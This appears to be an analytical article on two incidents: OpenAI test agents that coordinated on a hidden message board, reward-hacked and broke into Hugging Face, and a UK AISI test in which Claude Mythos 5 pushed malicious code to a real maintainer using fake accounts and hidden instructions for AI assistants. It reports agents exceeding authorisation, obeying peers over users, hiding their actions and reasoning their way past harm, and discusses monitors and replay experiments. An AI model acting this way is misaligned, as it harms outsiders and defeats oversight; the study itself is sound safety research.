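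Together, the agents reached several technical milestones that the investigators think even a very long-running agent would probably not have reached alone. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined, and it is unclear how much of their coordination was useful.

### Agents that risked their own task

An agent normally learns nothing about how its work is scored, because it stops running when it submits its answer. Agents could use the board to get around this by leaving behind a small program that would post a message there during scoring. Doing so did not help the agent itself, and could make it fail if the program malfunctioned. Other experiments could destroy an agent's target program or crash its computer. One volunteer announced such an experiment and never came back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

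The coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, and these recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. Many of the volunteers were also "poisoned", the board's word for an agent that had already seen a flag it hadn't earned. The agents thought the scorer would find the flag in a poisoned agent's record and fail that agent whatever it did next.

Some recruits needed persuading. One promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that the result could save hundreds of others and asked it to "please honor commit". The recruit was inclined not to waste its remaining budget, but it decided that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it did. Another recruit, which had a very large budget left, at first thought the trade was a bad one. After more pressure it wrote "Sacrifice rational", having concluded that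 its own prospects were probably close to zero anyway.

Such a sacrifice can pay for the group even though it never pays for the agent that makes it. Suppose an experiment costs one agent its whole chance of passing but raises the chance of 300 others by one percentage point each. The group gains:

300 × 0.01 − 1 = 2 passes

The poisoned agents already had the correct flag, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, so they were giving up far more than they thought.

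The agent that had first proposed leaving a program behind was less willing. It set one up itself, but estimated that the risk to its own task was larger than the benefit and deleted it minutes before submitting. Most agents still shared what they found, even when this did not help their own task, and the investigators saw no sign of agents leaving the common work to others. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

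### HOLD, VETO and quarrels

To avoid interfering with one another, the agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone for a while, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to end an activity. An "owner" was the agent responsible for a shared file or job.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to upload it, because only the owner was allowed to change the file. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

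In another case an agent followed the rule by announcing a riskier step and allowing a veto, but it gave the others only about 40 seconds, too little time for a real chance to object. Nobody answered in time, and the agent went ahead.

The agents also came into conflict. One complained that another's servers kept blocking its work and had "ignored our pause requests". Another found that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD and considered whether the change was careless or malicious. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. After that, at least 19 agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, so that readers could check that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

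The agents spread bad theories as easily as good methods. Their computers occasionally reset, and one agent claimed, on very little evidence, to have proved that the resets were periodic. Its prediction failed. Another agent later made a similar claim and persuaded others to hurry their experiments before a predicted wave of resets, which did not come.

### The agent that obeyed "GO"

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one wrote that the user had authorised only an attack on the target server. This rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the board in the hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. One explained: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

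OpenAI gives an example of an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then wrote GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent carried on, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

Agents used GO on the board to coordinate work. The sender of a GO could confirm that another agent's step wouldn't clash with anyone else's, but had no right to permit it to enter another company's systems. The first agent had correctly worked out what its user had allowed, but then accepted a peer's word instead. In an office, an agent with this habit might treat "go ahead" from a supplier's agent as approval from its own manager.

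Agents could also use the board to restrain each other. One proposed sending a polite e-mail to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Because it would have to use an e-mail account on a system the agents had broken into, it asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the e-mail as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. Both agents were using stolen access at the time, so they applied a sensible rule to only a small part of what they were doing.

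A few agents refused altogether. One noted that other agents were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Another agent decided not to restart or delete any of Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen logins.

No agent told a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

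### Why it happened, according to OpenAI

OpenAI names four patterns that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Training had rewarded cheating before. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it into its answer. It briefly considered whether this was allowed, decided "We just need solve. Fine." and received a high reward. In its review, OpenAI found that such attempts to probe systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

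Persistence makes an agent useful on long tasks, but it also meant that these agents rarely gave up on impossible ones. Those with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. The test gave them no good way to stop, because an agent that correctly reported that its task was impossible would have failed just like one that had made a mistake.

The unauthorised communication began two months before the attack, during tasks unrelated to hacking. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file from a protein database and couldn't get it. It guessed that another agent might have it and left a note asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and started writing their own. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

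OpenAI believes that this behaviour grew out of its multi-agent training, in which a model may start sub-agents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. In its view, the model learned that working with other agents was useful, and then did so even where it had no such tool. This training may also explain why the agents took orders from one another so readily. The explanation is plausible, but neither published account compares the research model with one that lacked this training. Anthropic could make such a comparison for Opus 4.8 when it removed the business tasks from that model's training.

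Anderson, who studies groups of agents at the Cooperative AI Foundation, would find the behaviour less worrying if OpenAI is right that sub-agent training explains most of it. If agents instead learn to band together simply because it helps them earn reward, changing one part of the training might not be enough.

People also missed several chances to stop the agents. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security tool's alert to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared system as a message board. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity brought that system down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not realise how important the messages were, and the agents had a new board the next day.

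### How much the production set-up would have helped

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym breaks into systems outside its task. In early experiments, running the model with the harness and standing instructions that customers get could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

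This is strong evidence that the set-up mattered, since an ordinary customer's agent would have been much less likely to behave this way. But even if each agent is a hundred times less likely to break the rules, a large group can still be almost certain to include one that does. Suppose 5% of agents would break the rules in the test set-up and 0.05% with the customers' version. If 10,000 independent agents run at once, at least one is almost certain to break the rules in either case, and its discovery can tempt the others. However, the expected number of rule-breakers would fall from 500 to five, and a message board that only five agents would use is much less dangerous.

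OpenAI also has a tool that monitors a model's chain of thought, but it was not running on these tests. The company reports that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents' reasoning was remarkably open. But OpenAI improved some of its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

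OpenAI has since expanded this monitoring and isolated its test systems more strictly. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and to give them practice in distrusting instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. The incident supports this view, because the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

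### How far to trust the investigation

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published thoughts are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their findings.

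At first they had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. By the end they had about 1,300, which covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. To check that coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find who had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for another six.

No team could read this much material in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it by hand. Some errors went unnoticed for some time: one agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

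The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but aren't confident they would have detected them. They had no access to the research model.

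These limits affect some findings more than others. The message count comes from pattern searches that another researcher could repeat, and OpenAI's own report describes the same main events. The agents' motives are less certain because an AI model classified them. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker still, since it depends on a model detecting deception by copies of itself.

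### Warning shot or outlier?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. On this reading, the agents did limited damage this time but showed that they could escape from a test, organise themselves and break into a well-defended company without human direction. Other companies' models will soon be able to do the same.

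In its technical report, OpenAI also describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of events. This is partly right, since the agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets and fewer safeguards than usual, and were assigned to break into software. A company that uses an agent to submit its travel expenses is unlikely to create all of these conditions at once.

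But some of the conditions are ordinary. The May notes came from agents that were missing a file, a common problem in offices, and those agents were not working on a hacking test. Impossible deadlines are common too. The warning-shot reading therefore seems better supported, as long as it means that agents can behave like this under pressure and not that they usually do. OpenAI's view has moved in this direction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw mainly a security problem, but now attributes the attack to models that resorted to unwanted strategies on hard tasks. The attack remains the most severe case of this kind that the company has found.

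### Whether the group was worse than its members

Anderson draws the broader lesson that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to a group. Agents that seem safe when tested one at a time may do things together that none would have done alone. The incident fits this claim. Agents cited one another's behaviour as a reason to continue, and the one that obeyed GO might otherwise have stopped. The experiments that sacrificed one agent for the others make sense only in a group.

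The main difficulty, as Anderson acknowledges, is that the agents on the board were not a random sample. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that met there may have needed little encouragement. A better test would give similar agents the same impossible tasks, let only some of them read the board, and compare how many in each group attack an outside company. The published accounts include no such comparison. They show that the agents could do much more as a group, but it is less clear how much the group worsened their intentions.

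Anderson also points out that copies of one model are likely to go wrong together. Hundreds of agents switched to attacking Hugging Face within hours, although there is no sign that they were waiting for an opportunity. A developer that looks only for models with a hidden, lasting plan would miss this danger. Anderson recommends always monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. The outside investigation did not meet this standard, since it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study transcripts that included GPT-5.6 Sol's own.

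### Whether the goal grew

Anderson's most ambitious claim is that rogue groups will tend towards larger goals than those of the agents that form them. An agent with a large goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others. If agents in a group sometimes pick up new goals, the larger goals will spread further for the same reason. And if people keep shutting such groups down, the ones that survive will be the most persistent and best hidden.

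The incident only partly supports the first of these arguments. The agents did look for one another when they got stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious.

The agents' final goal drifted little, though their methods became far more ambitious. They went from studying one program to controlling servers at another company, and some stopped thinking about their own exercise and worked on whatever might help the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Yet almost all the attackers in the investigators' sample still wanted to know about the scorer, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest in the attack when it did not help with the test. Anderson accepts that the aim stayed narrow and calls the evidence mixed. That evidence mostly ends on 13 July. Over the next six days, which the outside investigators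 did not examine, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The agents attacked Hugging Face even though their aim was narrow. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test can do serious damage if it concludes that another company holds the answer. But the goal still affects what would stop the agent. These agents would probably have lost their reason to attack if they had received confirmation that their flags were good enough, whereas a group seeking control for its own sake would have carried on.

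The agents rebuilt the message board after OpenAI had wiped it, probably because the habit of using improvised channels remained in the model's weights, which deleting the messages did not change. According to OpenAI, the research model had been in training during the weeks when agents were using the first board, and agents that used improvised channels had sometimes earned higher rewards. PHASEONE10841 does not seem to have had information about any earlier board when it started its own, so the board's return is probably not evidence for Anderson's third argument.

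## The UK test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project

Days after OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, an agent in another security exercise attacked a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Without being asked to, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI later replayed the attack in a simulator to find out whether the agent had identified its target as a real person, and whether doing so would have stopped the attack.

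### The task and the conditions

The agent had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag from a server in the last one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing an existing exercise with a new one and ran seven models a total of 122 times. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous use, to measure the models' full ability. Nobody told the agents to leave real people alone. Before the test, it was not clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed to be told this.

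In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the rules. This may have pushed it towards more extreme methods, as impossible tasks did at OpenAI. But in other runs, an agent behaved the same way even though it had all the instructions it needed.

AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs. Nine were Mythos 5 runs (21% of that model's total) and one was a GPT-5.6 Sol run (3%). These figures are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this, because one agent took most of the 19 actions during a long effort. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

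### From a blocked network to a stranger's project

1. The agent looked for a way into the first network, as its task required. When the direct routes seemed blocked, it needed another way in.
2. It searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for projects that matched the theme of the exercise. It found a small one whose maintainer used an AI coding assistant. If a computer in the test network ran this software, malicious code added to the project might reach that computer. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack.
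3. The agent needed an account to approach the maintainer. GitHub suspended the first two it created, but the third worked.
4. It reported an invented bug. The report asked the maintainer to run a harmful program and contained hidden instructions for any AI assistant that read it.
5. It submitted a pull request containing malicious code and created more identities to press the maintainer to accept it.
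6. When somebody challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

Each step served the one before, and the agent's aim was still to find the flag.

On 28 July the agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, set off an alert. AISI ended all the runs within an hour. A member of the public had been suspicious of the code and had opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

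### Replaying the attack with better information

During the attack, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI (2026) summarised its investigation of this on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

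The researchers went back to the point where the agent was about to submit its pull request and had the harness compact the conversation into a summary. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones. They then made as many as 16 further edits, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. In separate edits, for example, they wrote that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would have consequences for real people.

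The model resumed its task from the edited summary, as if it had learned these facts earlier. A simulator generated realistic responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet. Each model had 225 runs, 25 for each even number of edits from 0 to 16. A run counted as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to. The researchers also gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

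It took about four edits before Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. The edits had no effect on what it did. It continued the attack in every run with all 16 edits, as it did with none.

The researchers then added a section that described the maintainer as real, told the agent not to attack and told it to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is alarming, although developers would usually put such an order in the main instructions rather than in a summary. The direct order cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, whereas facts about who would get hurt had made no difference.

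Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of the 2,250 runs.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but little or none for the other models. A model that isn't sure whether somebody is real may still give the cautious answer to a question about harm, so the evidence that a model acted against its own judgment is strongest for those three.

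### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. It argued that a file of instructions for an AI assistant showed the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger. This assumes the exercise required the attack. It treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

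Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason and counted them in the models' answers. Mythos 5 gave the most, and every invalid reason from any model supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 were just careless, some of its invalid reasons should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 edits. The further the attack had gone, the more often the model said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence probably doesn't explain this increase. The researchers showed Opus 5 the agent's commands and their results, but not its reasoning, and asked whether this evidence linked the maintainer to the exercise. Opus 5 judged that the evidence counted against a link in 18 runs and supported a link in only one. In the other six, it found no evidence either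 way.

### A hundred new scenarios

To see whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers had eight models attempt 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of long, unsuccessful efforts. The table shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason in its chain of thought when it didn't go that far.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
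|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
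| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mainly stopped at obstacles and may attack once it can get past them. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, since most of its runs filled the context window before reaching their turn limit. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its figure may not show what it would do on the real internet.

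Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely got as far as an attack here, but they often continued one in the replays. According to the replayed summary, they had already created an account and posted the hidden instructions. A model may be more likely to continue an attack than to start one, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### How Anthropic's account differs

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day that AISI published its results. The two organisations had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and they agree on the main facts. Anthropic counts the same nine runs and writes that they affected real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, which is compatible with Anthropic's account because the agent's messages reached people even though its attack failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude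 Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

The accounts differ on why newer Claude models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the disagreement as a choice between better training and awareness of being tested. AISI doesn't rule out better training but isn't confident that it is the cause. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models suspected this much more often.

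AISI's caution seems right. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it has no such suspicion. Better training could also have produced both changes, and Anthropic can check this more easily because it knows how the training changed. A fairer comparison would use scenarios that the newer models believe are ordinary work.

### Ignorance, neglect or disbelief

An agent that would call an attack harmful might still carry it out because it doesn't know, while working, that anyone will get hurt. Or it might know this but never think about it, or believe that the people involved aren't real.

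Sixteen edits changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. Better information should have reduced the attacks if ignorance were the cause, so ignorance can't explain the replays. It may have contributed to the original attack, in which the agent described real people as simulated in its own summaries.

There is better evidence that the model has sound judgment but doesn't use it. Depending on the model, between 43% and 89% of the attacking runs in the replays contained no reasoning about real-world harm. The effect of a direct order also fits this explanation, because an agent can obey "do not attack" without working out who might suffer. But in the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 reasoned about possible real-world harm in 40% of its attacks and went ahead anyway, so neglect is only part of the explanation.

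Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, which supports the third explanation. However, in the new scenarios it described the internet services it used as real more often than as simulated. Its poor reasons also suggest that the belief followed from the plan. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training the model to complete tasks favoured it. They had no access to the training details, so their evidence for this cause is indirect.

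The simulator makes these results harder to interpret, because in a replay the belief that nobody is real is correct. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9% of these runs, so this probably had little effect. The most likely explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour is that it often doesn't think about harm and, when it does, tends to find a reason to continue.

In the main comparison, one copy of the model answered the question and another did the task. A better experiment would have the same agent say whether the next step would harm a real person, then continue with its answer still in its working text. A control group would answer an unrelated question. If attacks became rare only among the agents asked about harm, they had been failing to use a judgment they could already make. If those agents called the step harmful and took it anyway, that failure would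 not explain the attacks.

Another experiment could test whether an agent's goal shapes its belief that the maintainer is simulated. Two groups of agents would receive the same facts about the maintainer, but attacking would help only one group with its task. The other group might be writing a description of the project. If only the first group concluded that the maintainer was simulated, the goal would be shaping the belief. Researchers might also be able to use small classifiers, like those Arghal and colleagues used to decode a model's plans, to detect whether an agent treats a person as real without asking it directly, which would draw its attention to the matter.

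### What the gap means for supervising sub-goals

The replays show that a model's answers in conversation, such as GPT-4o's refusal in Thorstad's cancer example, can tell us little about the sub-goals an agent will adopt when it gets stuck. A manager may ask the office agent whether it would take a password from somebody's notes, get a sensible answer, and later find that it had taken one. Answers can also vary, as when AISI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview about their own cheating in tests and each called it acceptable on some occasions and unacceptable on others.

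Clear prohibitions are worth including, since an order was far more effective than information at stopping Mythos 5. But the order sometimes failed, and nobody can list every harmful sub-goal in advance, so monitoring is still necessary.

A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation may accept the same bad reasons as the agent. In some earlier tests by Anthropic, a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions described a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these cases, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. The problem also occurs outside tests, since OpenAI found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. One remedy is for the monitor to judge the actions and their results first, without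 the agent's reasoning, as Opus 5 did when it found little evidence linking the maintainer to the exercise.
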